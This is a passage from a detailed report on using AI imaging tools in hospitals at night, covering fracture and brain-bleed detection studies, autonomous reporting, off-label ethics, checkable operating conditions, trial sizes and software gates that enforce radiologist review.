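At Valenciennes General Hospital in northern France, emergency physicians read X-rays first, and a radiologist reports them within 12 hours on working days or 24 hours at weekends. For *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution*, Parpaleix, Parsy and colleagues (2023) collected the limb and chest X-rays of 1,772 patients from 2020 and later ran them through software from the company Milvue. The physicians had misread 172 cases (9.7%) and the software misread 211 (11.9%). Both misread the same 17 cases, when about 20 would be expected if their errors were unrelated. The physicians and the software therefore failed on mostly different patients, which is encouraging because the errors of radiologists and software overlapped on head scans.

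The physicians had not used the software, though, so the study does not show that they would have done better with it. They and the software disagreed in 349 cases, and the physicians were right in 194 of them. If they had always deferred to the software, they would have made 211 errors instead of 172. To improve on their own results, they would have had to choose correctly in more than 56% of the disagreements, the share they got right without the software. The reference standard was also weak where the physician and the radiologist agreed, because a senior radiologist reviewed only the cases on which they differed. The lead author co-founded Milvue and chairs it.

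Evidence from people who did use such software is better. The Milan study discussed next cites a meta-analysis of commercial fracture software in which readers' sensitivity rose from 67% to 80% with AI, while their specificity hardly changed (96% and 95%). The second premise therefore has reasonable general support for fractures. The Milan study tested it on real night shifts.

### Fracture software on night shifts in Milan

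*Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (Albano, Vignati and colleagues, 2026) studies a specialist orthopaedic hospital whose emergency department treats minor injuries. A radiologist works there for 12 hours a day. At night, an orthopaedist with 5 to 30 years' experience in trauma reads the X-rays and treats the patient, with the help of residents. A radiologist reviews every image the next morning. If the radiologist disagrees, the hospital enters the case in a register and can call the patient back.

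In February 2025, the hospital gave the orthopaedists BoneView, a program from the French company Gleamer that draws a solid box around a suspected fracture and a dotted box around a doubtful one. Albano and colleagues used the register to compare the five months before with the five months after, covering 28,655 patients in total.

| | Without AI, September 2024 to January 2025 | With AI, February to June 2025 |
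|---|---|---|
| Patients X-rayed | 13,813 | 14,842 |
| Patients recalled | 31 (0.22%) | 27 (0.18%) |
| Recalled for a missed fracture | 16 | 13 |
| Treatment changed after recall | 9 (0.065%) | 7 (0.047%) |

The fall in recalls was not statistically significant (p = 0.42 in the results, although the discussion gives 0.36). The percentages in the last row are recalculated from the counts because the paper prints them as 0.0006% and 0.0005%, about a hundred times too low. Somebody probably added a percent sign without multiplying the fraction by 100.

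Albano and colleagues conclude that their results do not support introducing the software on orthopaedic night shifts, though the results do not show that it is useless either. Missed fractures fell by 24% per patient, but there were so few that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of almost two thirds to a rise of more than half. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a 24% fall would need about 200,000 patients in each period, and this hospital would need nearly six years per period to reach that number. The researchers acknowledge that their study was underpowered and call it a pilot.

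The comparison has two further weaknesses. The periods cover different months, so the mix of injuries may have changed with the season. The morning radiologist, whose opinion decided what counted as an error, could also see the AI's marks in the second period, which could distort the count in either direction. If the software left a fracture unmarked, the radiologist might miss it as the orthopaedist had, and nobody would record the error. The radiologist might also recall a patient because of a mark that the orthopaedist had dismissed. No patients came back for extra X-rays in the first period, but three did in the second, and the software had highlighted the suspicious areas in those three cases.

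Most importantly, the software was used under supervision. An orthopaedist trained to recognise fractures looked at every image, with the patient at hand and the authority to ignore the software. The study tested whether a competent reader gains from a second opinion, and found no clear gain in a group that already made few mistakes. The researchers point out that less expert readers might gain more. Those readers might also be less able to recognise a false mark.

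### Can errors wait until morning?

Errors involving minor fractures can usually be corrected later. In all 16 Milan patients whose treatment changed, the new treatment was still conservative, and nobody needed an operation that the orthopaedist had not planned. A patient with a missed foot fracture may have a painful night, but the hospital can telephone in the morning.

Errors about a suspected brain bleed or a blocked artery usually cannot wait until morning. In Nottingham and the German network, a radiologist or radiology trainee read the scans at night, so few errors were left for the morning review. The Nottingham follow-up found no documented harm, and none of the patients with missed bleeds in the German network died because of the miss. Defenders of delayed review can cite these results, but the results don't justify a policy that leaves several times as many errors until morning.

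The review may also come later than the next morning. At Valenciennes, the radiologist's report could take 24 hours at weekends. The correction then has to reach the patient, who may have gone home, given the wrong telephone number or moved to another hospital. The hospital can therefore rely on the third premise only if it knows how long its review takes, it can trace patients afterwards, and the condition is unlikely to get much worse in the meantime.

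### Do daytime results hold at night?

Head-CT software showed no sign of performing worse after midnight on the night scans at the French trauma centre. The fourth premise is weaker when applied to the people using the software, because daytime tests with radiologists do not cover those who read scans at night. A hospital could rightly reply that it will test the night arrangement, but the test has to come before anyone relies on the software's output.

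A silent trial is a safe way to begin because nobody treating the patients sees the software's output. The software processes new scans as they arrive, and researchers later compare its results with the specialists' findings. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used this design in several centres. A hospital could do the same with its night scans to learn how many bleeds the tool misses between 20:00 and 08:00. To learn how emergency physicians react to a flag or its absence, it would also need a period in which they see the output while a radiologist still reads every scan promptly. How much testing is enough depends on how much the new use differs from the tested one, which the next section discusses.

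### A Danish test of an off-label use

Researchers can also test a new use on old images. Plesner, Müller and colleagues did this in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Radiology, August 2024). They used a commercial tool, which Hall (2024) identifies as Annalise Enterprise CXR, off-label to exclude disease, so that a normal chest X-ray could in principle receive an automatic report. According to a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher, the vendor put the tool's 85 separate predictions on a common scale and used the highest as the probability that the X-ray showed anything remarkable (*AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays*, 2024).

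The sample was 1,961 adults who had a chest X-ray at one of four Danish hospitals in the first 12 days of January 2020. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the software's output, judged 1,231 of the X-rays remarkable and 730 unremarkable. The researchers then tried several thresholds. The last column below is calculated from the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity of the tool | Unremarkable X-rays correctly excluded | Remarkable X-rays wrongly excluded |
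|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | about 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | about 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | about 25 |

Lowering sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% spares radiologists 165 more normal X-rays but adds about 11 missed abnormal ones. Lowering it further to 98.0% spares them only 41 more and adds about 12 more misses. At 98.0%, about 6% of the automatic "normal" reports would be wrong.

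The most useful finding for night work is that the tool's misses were more often critical than those in the original radiology reports. When the researchers set the tool to the reports' sensitivity of 87.2%, both missed the same number of remarkable X-rays, but 27 of the tool's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the reports' (p = 0.01). In the press release, Plesner attributes this to radiologists interpreting an image in light of the patient's clinical situation, which the software does not do. The tool matched the reports' rate of critical misses only at a sensitivity of 95.4% or more. A hospital therefore cannot establish that its tool is as safe as the doctor on duty by showing only that it is no less sensitive.

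No patient in the study received an automatic report, and the researchers left out X-rays on which the software produced an error. Plesner called for a prospective trial at one of the suggested thresholds before widespread use. The silent trial by Storey and colleagues is a step toward such a trial for this kind of tool. *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a larger UK study that compared a different product, ChestLink, with 82,761 clinical reports. This is a weaker test than the Danish one, because a finding missed by both the software and the clinical report counts as agreement.

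Companies are developing software that drafts reports for a clinician to approve. Harrison.ai, which now sells the former Annalise products, has received FDA breakthrough designation for such software, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Aidoc (2026) announced the same designation in June for a program that drafts text for chest X-rays and leaves final approval to the clinician. The designation is meant to speed a product's path to patients and does not authorise its sale.

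### Tools authorised to work alone

Regulators do not always require a clinician's reading. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a European CE mark in 2022 for reporting chest X-rays that show no abnormalities. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, ChestLink is in class IIb, the EU's second-highest risk class for medical devices.

Danish researchers tested autonomous chest X-ray reporting with other software before they turned to the Annalise tool. Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, compared the AI's results with clinical radiology reports. The 1,529 patients came from emergency departments and outpatient clinics, AuntMinnie reports, and the software sorted their X-rays into "high-confidence normal" and everything else. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’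 chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite this study and one other as finding sensitivities above 99% and specificities of 28% to 67%. At those settings, between a third and almost three quarters of the normal X-rays would still go to a radiologist, along with nearly all the abnormal ones.

Breast screening followed in September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara announced a class IIb certificate for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist reads every other examination. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reported it as a first for breast AI. Vara credits the certificate to a monitoring system as well as to the model. The system tracks changes in the mammography equipment and daily signs of performance at each site, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if they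 move outside set limits. Vara also cites its study of 461,818 women as an important part of the evidence, but this does not mean that the autonomous mode was tested on all of them.

Screening for diabetic eye disease is the oldest of these precedents in the US, where the FDA first authorised an autonomous product in 2018. The product is for adults with diabetes in primary care who do not already have a diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. If the photographs are too poor to grade, the software gives no result, and staff have to take new ones or refer the patient.

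The hypothetical hospital cannot rely on these precedents for its triage tool. The autonomous products label an image "normal" only when the software is highly confident, and they send doubtful cases to a person. The hospital's tool leaves a head scan unflagged whenever it scores below a threshold chosen for sorting a list. Patients being screened can also usually wait. When Vara's system returns a site to full radiologist reading, the mammograms can stay in the queue until a radiologist is free. If a similar safeguard tripped at 02:00 in the hypothetical hospital, the scans would need a radiologist who is asleep.

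Even an authorised tool may not be allowed to work alone everywhere. Nash and colleagues explain that UK rules on medical radiation rule out autonomous reporting by requiring a human operator to sign off each report. But a radiologist who signs at 08:00 would presumably satisfy that requirement even if the emergency physician had acted on the software's result six hours earlier, so the rule offers little protection at night.

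Nash and colleagues raise two practical problems that apply at any hour. First, a patient with a normal image may still need further tests. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, for example, may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is clear. Second, once radiologists stop reading the normal images, a hospital can no longer find the software's misses by comparing its results with their reports. The researchers suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has passed. If one automatic report in 180 is wrong, as at the strictest Danish threshold, a sample of 100 would contain no errors more than half the time, so hospitals would need large samples or continuous sampling.

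### The ethics of using a tool off-label

The restrictive position is that a hospital should use a tool only for what its maker designed it to do. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, calls off-label use unethical and "unacceptable" because of the danger to the patient. Its example is using software as the first reader when its maker designed it as the second. This position is easy to apply and does not depend on a tired doctor's judgement. It is easiest to defend where a radiologist is available, because the patient then loses little if the hospital refuses the off-label use.

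Whitney and colleagues are more permissive. They accept that off-label use of imaging AI can be medically and ethically problematic, but argue that a complete ban could forgo real benefits. They compare three models of ethical responsibility and favour a forward-looking, collective one, in which developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients or their representatives agree on safeguards in advance. This has a practical advantage in an emergency department, because patients' representatives can help write the night policy on behalf of patients who are too confused at 02:00 to weigh up an off-label use.

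Opinion outside the specialist literature is divided too. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a UK pilot survey, Smith and Ives (2025) asked 42 people, mostly patients and health professionals, about a rule that professionals should use AI only for its designed purpose. Some thought the rule would stifle innovation, and one compared off-label AI with prescribing diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others thought the designed use was the most likely to have been evaluated. The sample is too small to show which view is more common.

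The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because a doctor who prescribes off-label normally understands the drug and chooses it for a particular patient. A hospital that leaves a triage tool running overnight makes a single choice for all patients, and the physician who sees the flags may not know that the use is off-label. One of Smith and Ives's respondents predicted that less experienced people would use tools approved for clinicians working within their competence. Another thought it fair to hold professionals responsible for using AI only if they had a viable option not to. By that standard, most of the responsibility for off-label use at night belongs to the managers who arranged it.

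Neither position gives the same answer for every tool. The table applies each of them to four situations at night.

| Decision to be made | Who is available | Restrictive position | Permissive position, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can wait until morning, such as a routine chest X-ray | Nobody who can read the image | Wait for the specialist | Let the tool sort the morning list |
| Urgent, but errors are mostly correctable, such as a minor fracture | A clinician who can read the image | Use the tool only if its label covers that clinician | Use it, and review every image in the morning |
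| Urgent, and errors are hard to undo, such as a suspected brain bleed | A non-specialist, with a radiologist on the telephone | Hide the flags and ring about the scans | A flag can prompt a call, but a missing flag must not prevent one |
| Urgent, and errors are hard to undo | A non-specialist, with no radiologist within reach | Decide on transfer from the patient's condition | A flag can support a transfer, but a missing flag must not prevent one |

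In the first two situations, the positions have similar consequences. The Milan arrangement fits the second situation, and its morning review would be sensible even without AI.

Under the permissive position, the software may only add care for a patient with a suspected bleed. This removes the worst danger in principle, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that some physicians will take a missing flag as reassurance whatever the policy. In the hypothetical hospital, requiring the physician to ring about every head scan is safer, and at ten scans a night it is probably affordable. If the hospital won't pay for that, ringing about every flagged or worrying patient is next best, provided the hospital checks whether physicians still ring about unflagged patients.

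The restrictive position is hardest to defend in a remote hospital that cannot reach a radiologist. Some patients there will have a bleed that nobody suspects, and hiding the flags leaves them with no chance of an early transfer. But if the hospital took the permissive position, used the example tool and transferred every flagged patient, about two out of three of those transfers would be unnecessary. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far away the neurosurgeons are, how risky the journey is and whether another ambulance is left for the next emergency.

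## How to write operating conditions that can be checked

A hospital can require its physicians to call the radiologist even when no flag appears, but this protects patients only if the hospital can check whether they call. The same applies to any other condition a hospital sets for a tool or its users. Engineers of automated cars faced this problem before hospitals did and have a method for writing such conditions down.

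### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is an explicit description of the conditions in which an automated system should work safely. For a car, it might specify road types, weather, speed range and hours of the day. Christensen, Köster and colleagues trace the idea to the car industry in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), and note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has extended it to any system based on AI.

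The description lists the parameters that matter and the range allowed for each, such as a speed of up to 60 km/h. It also explains how the parameters depend on each other, as a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed. Christensen and colleagues consider these dependencies especially hard to define in advance. In a hospital, a radiologist may be able to read every head scan within 15 minutes when covering one emergency department but not four. A specification that sets a minimum staffing level and a deadline separately can therefore permit a combination that doesn't work.

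Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed operational design domains for AI systems, including general-purpose models. She argues that nobody can properly assess the risks of a system without defined limits, because it has too many possible uses. Once developers state the conditions a system is meant to operate in, they and their auditors can look for hazards within those conditions and for ways the system might end up outside them.

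Khlaaf also separates what a system is meant to do from the harm it must not cause. In her driving example, the car has to get into the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Similarly, the head-CT tool should move suspected bleeds to the top of the list, and a missing flag should not lead to a patient going home before a radiologist has read the scan. The hypothetical hospital could meet the first of these requirements every night without meeting the second.

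### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts usually write the operational design domain early in development, when they have little experience of the system in use. Christensen and colleagues propose calculating it afterwards from records of the conditions in which the system has operated. Each record becomes a point with one coordinate for each parameter. For head scans, the coordinates might be the patient's age, the thickness of the image slices and the minutes until somebody read the scan.

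The method then measures how close a new situation, x, is to each recorded point. This closeness, written α₁(x) for the first point, is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The overall score combines the closeness to all N points:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If a new scan has a closeness of 0.5 to one earlier case, 0.4 to another and almost 0 to the rest, its score is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. The scan is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Developers use held-back records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes only a small, agreed share of acceptable situations. If a situation they know to be unacceptable scores too high, the method shrinks the reach of the points that contribute most to its score.

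This method could be useful for scanner settings, where a hospital may have thousands of records but no simple rule. It could not produce the whole specification, because it handles only parameters that vary continuously, and a radiologist's qualification does not. Christensen and colleagues tested it only on artificial data and one aviation problem.

A bigger difficulty is that records of use do not show whether the use was safe. If the hypothetical hospital entered a year of its own nights as acceptable cases, the method would place use at 02:00 without a radiologist inside the domain because it had happened often. To prevent this, someone would first have to label those nights unacceptable, which is the decision the specification was supposed to settle.

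### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

The comparison works well for the images. A tool that reads scans performs well in some conditions, and its manufacturer has tested only some of those. Users need to know when they are working outside the tested conditions. Most of these conditions are as easy to measure as a car's speed, because the scanner stores its settings with each image.

The reviewer's competence and attention are much harder to measure than the type of road. A hospital's imaging system can record that a radiologist opened a scan at 02:07 and saved a reading at 02:11, but not whether she noticed a thin layer of blood beside the skull. The hospital has to judge competence by credentials and attention by log times. Both can mislead, because radiologists with the same title differ in specialty, and a tired reader can take longer and still be less accurate. The hospital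 can therefore use these measures to detect a missing or late review, but not to confirm that a review was good.

A clinical tool can also change the conditions it depends on. A radiologist may read a scan more or less carefully depending on whether the tool flagged it, so her accuracy without the tool is not a reliable measure of her accuracy with it.

An automated car also has a simpler fallback than a hospital. If fog comes down, the car can slow down and stop somewhere safe. If an operating condition fails at 02:00, the hospital can switch the tool off, but the patient with a head injury still needs a diagnosis. A clinical specification therefore has to name the people who take over, and they have to be available that night.

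### A specification for the head-CT tool

The table gives a full specification for the triage tool in the hypothetical hospital, by day and by night. The numbers are invented. A real hospital would base them on the manufacturer's test evidence and on how quickly its own staff make decisions.

| Condition | Vague wording | Checkable wording | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with a suspected bleed | Aged 18 or over, with a head CT ordered by the emergency department | Date of birth and scan order |
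| Scanner and protocol | Good-quality CT | One of the two scanners tested with the tool; no contrast agent; slices no thicker than 5 mm | Settings stored with each image |
| Permitted use of the output | Decision support only | A flag may move a scan up the list or prompt a call; no patient goes home before a radiologist has read the scan | Time of the reading and time of discharge |
| Reviewer's qualification | Reviewed by a clinician | A radiologist with current credentials for emergency head CT and training on this tool | Log-in used for the reading, matched to the credentials and training registers |
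| Longest time to review | Prompt review | The radiologist saves a reading of every scan, flagged or not, within 15 minutes of its arrival | Arrival time of the images and saving time of the reading |
| Staffing | Adequate cover | One named radiologist for at most four emergency scans an hour, and a named second radiologist who answers within five minutes | Rota, hourly scan count and telephone log |
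| Required connections | System running normally | The tool returns a result or an error message for every scan within five minutes | Count of scans sent and messages returned |
| Exclusions | Unsuitable patients | No brain surgery or clot removal in the past 30 days | Operation records |
| Fallback mode | Use clinical judgement | The screen shows "no AI result"; the physician rings the first radiologist, after five minutes the second, and after ten the regional neurosurgical centre | Screen log and telephone log |

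In the row on permitted use, "Decision support only" can't be checked because it is a rule about how a physician thinks. No log records whether she sent a patient home because the flag was missing or because he seemed well. The checkable version instead specifies the order of two events, which the hospital can look up. It covers only discharge, because a physician may have to treat or transfer a patient who is getting worse before anybody has read the scan. The hospital could add treatments that are dangerous if a flag is wrong, such as reversing the effect of a blood thinner.

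The exclusions can miss patients whose records are incomplete. If an unconscious patient had brain surgery at another hospital, the local record shows no operation and the condition appears to be met. Excluding every patient whose history is unknown would be safer, but it might rule out many of the emergency patients who most need a quick reading. The radiologist is a useful second check because she can usually see signs of earlier surgery on the scan.

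Developers and hospitals often leave the fallback mode until last. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends that developers define what a system will do when an input is missing before any clinical evaluation, and suggests that the system withhold predictions that are too uncertain. The fallback row requires a visible message so that nobody mistakes a withheld result for a normal one.

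Software gates, described in the next section, can apply several of these conditions automatically.

### Why a deadline is better than a time of day

A manufacturer worried about nights might write "daytime use only". A hospital can easily check that condition, but meeting it does not mean that anybody is reviewing the output. The hospital's only radiologist may be busy with a long procedure at noon, and the tool would comply with the rule even while scans wait an hour with nobody overseeing it. The hospital would also have to switch the tool off at 02:00, even if a radiologist at home was providing full oversight by reading every scan within ten minutes.

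"Daytime" also needs a definition. The hypothetical hospital has a radiologist on site until 20:00, but in the radiology literature "after hours" commonly starts at 17:00. A condition such as "reviewed by a radiologist within 15 minutes" means the same at any hour, on a bank holiday and in a hospital with a different rota.

The best argument for the daytime rule is that everybody knows in advance whether it holds. By contrast, when a flag appears at 02:01, nobody can be sure that the radiologist will read the scan by 02:15. The specification combines three rows to deal with this uncertainty, so that the hospital checks the staffing condition at the start of the shift, measures the review time for each scan, and switches to the fallback mode when a deadline passes. A hospital that cannot measure review times or confirm who is on call would be better off with the daytime rule.

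The deadline for reading a scan has to come before the decision that depends on the reading, so a suspected bleed may need to be read within 15 minutes, while noon the next day might be soon enough for a possible lung nodule. The deadline also has to apply to each scan. If a radiologist reads 19 scans after 5 minutes each and the twentieth after 2 hours 25 minutes, the average is 12 minutes, which meets a 15-minute limit even though the twentieth patient may already have gone home. A hospital can report the share of scans read on time, but every late scan should trigger the fallback mode.

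A deadline can also cause hurried readings. The specification stops the clock only when the radiologist saves a reading, because otherwise she could open the images to meet the deadline and return to them later. She can still save a reading after only a glance. In the pathology experiment described earlier, time pressure made experts' estimates less accurate, which is a reason not to set a deadline shorter than patients need.

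### What the vendor states and what the hospital adds

Two documents from 2026 help to divide the work between vendor and hospital. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) is addressed to manufacturers. It is a draft, not regulation or guidance, and IMDRF (2026) agreed in March to publish it for 90 days of public consultation. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written by the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, is mainly for hospitals and radiology practices. The college's council approved it at the 2026 annual meeting, according to the college's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). The practice parameter is educational and does not set a legal standard of care.

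The table applies the two documents to the head-CT specification. The entries on review go further than either.

| Subject | What the vendor states and tests | What the hospital adds |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Scanners, settings and patient groups in the tests; reasons why the tool rejects a scan | Which of its own scanners send images, and test results from them |
| Users | Required qualifications; performance of those users with the tool | Names, credentials and training of the people on the rota |
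| Review | Whether safety depends on a later reading, of which scans and how soon | Who reads, where they work and how long they take |
| Failures | Messages for scans still in progress, completed or rejected | Backup readers and a manual procedure |
| Changes | Notice before each new version, with any change in performance | New training, and a new test where needed |

A vendor's most important task is to test the tool with the people who will use it. IMDRF distinguishes a test of the model on separate data from a clinical evaluation, which covers the whole device, including its user and its place in the workflow. When a tool influences a clinician's decision, manufacturers should consider studies that measure the clinician and the software together. Such studies would fill a gap for triage tools, because the core study that FDA requires tests the software alone.

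IMDRF also explains that the performance a tool needs depends partly on whether someone later in the workflow can catch its errors. If a vendor accepted a sensitivity of 90% because it assumed a radiologist would read every scan, it should tell the hospital about that assumption and how soon it expected each scan to be read.

This information fits in the draft's list of labelling elements, which includes the qualifications a user needs and when, and for how long, people should use the device. The seven elements of an intended-use statement include nothing about hours. "When" may refer only to the length of use, as with a wearable monitor, but a vendor could easily put a review deadline under that element. IMDRF adds that users who make time-critical decisions need to know when it is appropriate to rely on the output.

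Hospitals may have to ask vendors for this directly. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, held workshops with two makers of health AI, one of which makes software that helps radiologists read mammograms. They discussed a safety assurance method for machine learning that starts from the safety requirements of the whole system. Both companies judged the safety of their software mostly by performance measures such as sensitivity, and neither explicitly derived those measures from the safety requirements of the wider clinical system. The sample is very small and four years old, and the mammography company acknowledged that safety involves more than performance measures. Still, a hospital that asks only for test results may receive a sensitivity figure without learning who was supposed to catch the cases the software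 misses.

The hospital's first task is to decide who counts as a reviewer. The American College of Radiology recommends that only "qualified end-users" work with AI tools. The text put to its council defines them as licensed physicians who could provide the same medical service without the tool and are trained to judge whether its output is valid. That excludes an emergency physician who cannot read head CTs. The college represents radiologists, who benefit from such a rule, but reviewers need this competence to oversee the tool regardless of who proposes the rule.

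The college also recommends that each practice keep an inventory of its AI tools. Each entry should include the tool's version, its instructions for use, the rules for which images it receives and how qualified users will review its output. The rows on qualifications, staffing and review time fit naturally under the review of output. Before testing a tool on local scans, the practice should set the performance it will accept, so that it cannot lower the standard after seeing the results. It should also train staff to work without the tool during an outage and consider whether other members of the care team can see the output directly. In the hypothetical hospital, they can see it on the emergency department's screen.

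The parameter sets no deadline for review and no minimum staffing level, so each hospital has to choose its own. The college also suggests updating AI tools during low-impact periods, which many IT departments would take to mean overnight. This is sensible for a radiology department that works mainly by day, but in the hypothetical hospital it could take the tool offline while a lone emergency physician is looking at the screen and may mistake the outage for a run of normal scans.

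### Testing the tool on night scans

The specification permits night-time use if a radiologist reads from home within 15 minutes. The hospital still needs evidence that the tool and the people around it work as well at night as the daytime tests suggest. IMDRF describes study designs from retrospective studies and silent trials to prospective studies in the place where clinicians will use the device.

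A hospital can start by running the tool on archived head scans taken at night over the past two years and comparing the results with a specialist's reading. This will give an estimate of night-time sensitivity far sooner than new scans would. The hospital can then run a silent trial on new scans to check what the archive can't show, such as how many scans fail to reach the software, how long results take and whether the home workstation opens the images at 03:00.

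In both cases, a specialist has to read every scan so that the study also counts bleeds that the tool and the original report both missed.

### How many scans a trial needs

Suppose a trial includes n patients with bleeding and the tool misses none of them. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because a tool that misses one bleed in 200 will often find the first 50. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n bleeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

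(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses no more than 1% of bleeds, the hypothetical hospital would need to test it on about 300 patients with bleeding and find no misses. If 5% of head scans show bleeding, that requires 6,000 scans. At ten scans a night, a live trial would last 600 nights, or about 20 months. If 2% of scans show bleeding, the trial would need 15,000 scans and take more than four years.

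Any misses increase the requirement. The table gives the numbers needed for the same 1% bound.

| Misses in the trial | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Patients with bleeding | Scans at 5% prevalence | Nights at ten scans each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3.0 / n | 300 | 6,000 | 600 |
| 1 | about 4.7 / n | 475 | 9,500 | 950 |
| 2 | about 6.3 / n | 630 | 12,600 | 1,260 |

A bound of 1% suits a tool when the absence of a flag is supposed to rule out a bleed without further review. The example tool, with 90% sensitivity, would miss about 30 of the 300 bleeds and fail the test in the first few weeks. More night scans would give a more precise estimate of its sensitivity but would not change that result.

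When a radiologist supervises the tool, the hospital wants to know roughly how sensitive it is. With 300 bleeds, an observed sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. That is far more precise than the French trauma study could be with its 21 night-time bleeds.

The hospital can also apply the 3/n rule to bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist miss, but a 1% bound may be unrealistic here too. In the earlier example, where the tool had also missed half of the bleeds the radiologist missed, 2.5% of all bleeds were missed by both. Even if their errors were unrelated and only 0.5% were missed by both, a trial with 300 bleeds would have a 22% chance of no such misses. The hospital should therefore decide beforehand how many misses it will accept and recruit enough patients to allow for them.

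Hospitals can shorten a live trial by pooling their results. Six similar hospitals would need about 100 nights each instead of 600, if they use the same version of the tool and meet the same conditions. The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, already covers bleeding inside the skull and compares participating sites. The college says the registry checks the tool's output against labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. This makes it practical to check many cases, but if the report and the tool both miss a bleed, the registry counts the result as a correct negative, so it can supplement specialist rereading but not replace it.

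The other conditions in the specification take much less time to test, because every scan provides evidence, not just the one in twenty that shows bleeding. If radiologists read all 300 scans from 30 nights within 15 minutes, the 95% upper bound on the rate of late readings is 1%. This assumes that late readings are independent, but they are likely to cluster on nights when the radiologist is ill or the connection fails. Counting nights instead of scans gives a more cautious bound of 3/30, or 10% of nights with a late reading. A month is still enough to discover that an on-call arrangement doesn't work, and a hospital should find that out before paying a specialist to reread thousands of scans.

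### From supervised use to a new intended use

Supervised use follows the silent trial. Emergency physicians see the flags, and a radiologist still reads every scan within 15 minutes. IMDRF suggests trial periods with sufficient human oversight for tools in complex workflows.

The physician can write down what she would do with the patient before she hears the radiologist's reading. The hospital can then count the patients with bleeding whom she would have sent home. It can show the flags in some weeks and hide them in others to see whether they improve her decisions or make her too confident when no flag appears. The results will be imperfect because a physician who expects a radiologist's answer within minutes may decide less carefully than one working alone. IMDRF warns that over-reliance can develop over time and may not be detectable in early use.

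The last step depends on what the hospital wants to do with the output. If a radiologist still reads every scan promptly, the trial extends the validated scope to nights without changing the intended use, and the hospital can approve this itself. If the hospital wants emergency physicians to rely on the absence of a flag, the vendor has to change the intended use, and the vendor may need a regulator's authorisation first.

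Some regulators can approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. IMDRF mentions choosing settings for a site from a range the manufacturer has already validated. Such a plan might cover a lower threshold for night scans, but probably not a new group of users who rely on the tool to rule out bleeding, because the tool would then have a different purpose.

If the vendor declines, the use is still off-label, even if the trial results are good. The American College of Radiology allows for off-label use of triage software for diagnosis, but only after the practice has made an informed decision. An informed decision to rely on a missing flag would need evidence from several hundred patients with bleeding, and most hospitals would need at least a year to collect that from their own night cases.

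## Technical safeguards that keep a tool within its conditions

Once a hospital has written down a tool's operating conditions, it has to apply them to every scan, including those that arrive when nobody has time to consult a document. A gate is a software check that does this automatically. It sits between the tool and the people who see its output, and it allows, limits or blocks that output depending on whether the conditions hold.

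### One scan at 02:10

Suppose the hospital has adopted the specification for its head-CT tool, so a radiologist at home is supposed to read every overnight scan within 15 minutes. An 81-year-old man has fallen, and the scanner sends his images at 02:10. The gate takes seven steps within a few seconds.

1. Read the conditions. The gate collects the settings stored with the images, the patient's age and operation records, the version of the tool, the state of the connections and the night's rota.
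2. Check the input. The images come from a tested scanner, without contrast agent, in slices 3 mm thick, and the records show no recent brain surgery. If the slices were 6 mm thick, the gate would switch the tool off for this scan.
3. Check that a qualified reviewer is available. The rota names a radiologist, the credentials register lists her for emergency head CT, and she has received two scans in the past hour, which is below the limit of four.
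4. Choose a mode. The radiologist has not yet responded, so the gate chooses alert-only, the middle of its three modes.
5. Release or hold the output. In this mode, a flag may go to the radiologist but not to the emergency department's screen, which shows "not yet read" whatever the tool finds.
6. Start a timer. The gate asks the radiologist to read the scan and gives her five minutes to accept. A second timer allows 15 minutes for a saved reading.
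7. Record the event. The log receives the time, the tool's version, the result of each check, the mode and the person contacted.

The tool finishes at 02:12 and flags the scan, and the gate adds the flag to the request. If the radiologist accepts at 02:13, the gate moves the scan to normal mode. The gate stops the second timer when she saves her reading at 02:21.

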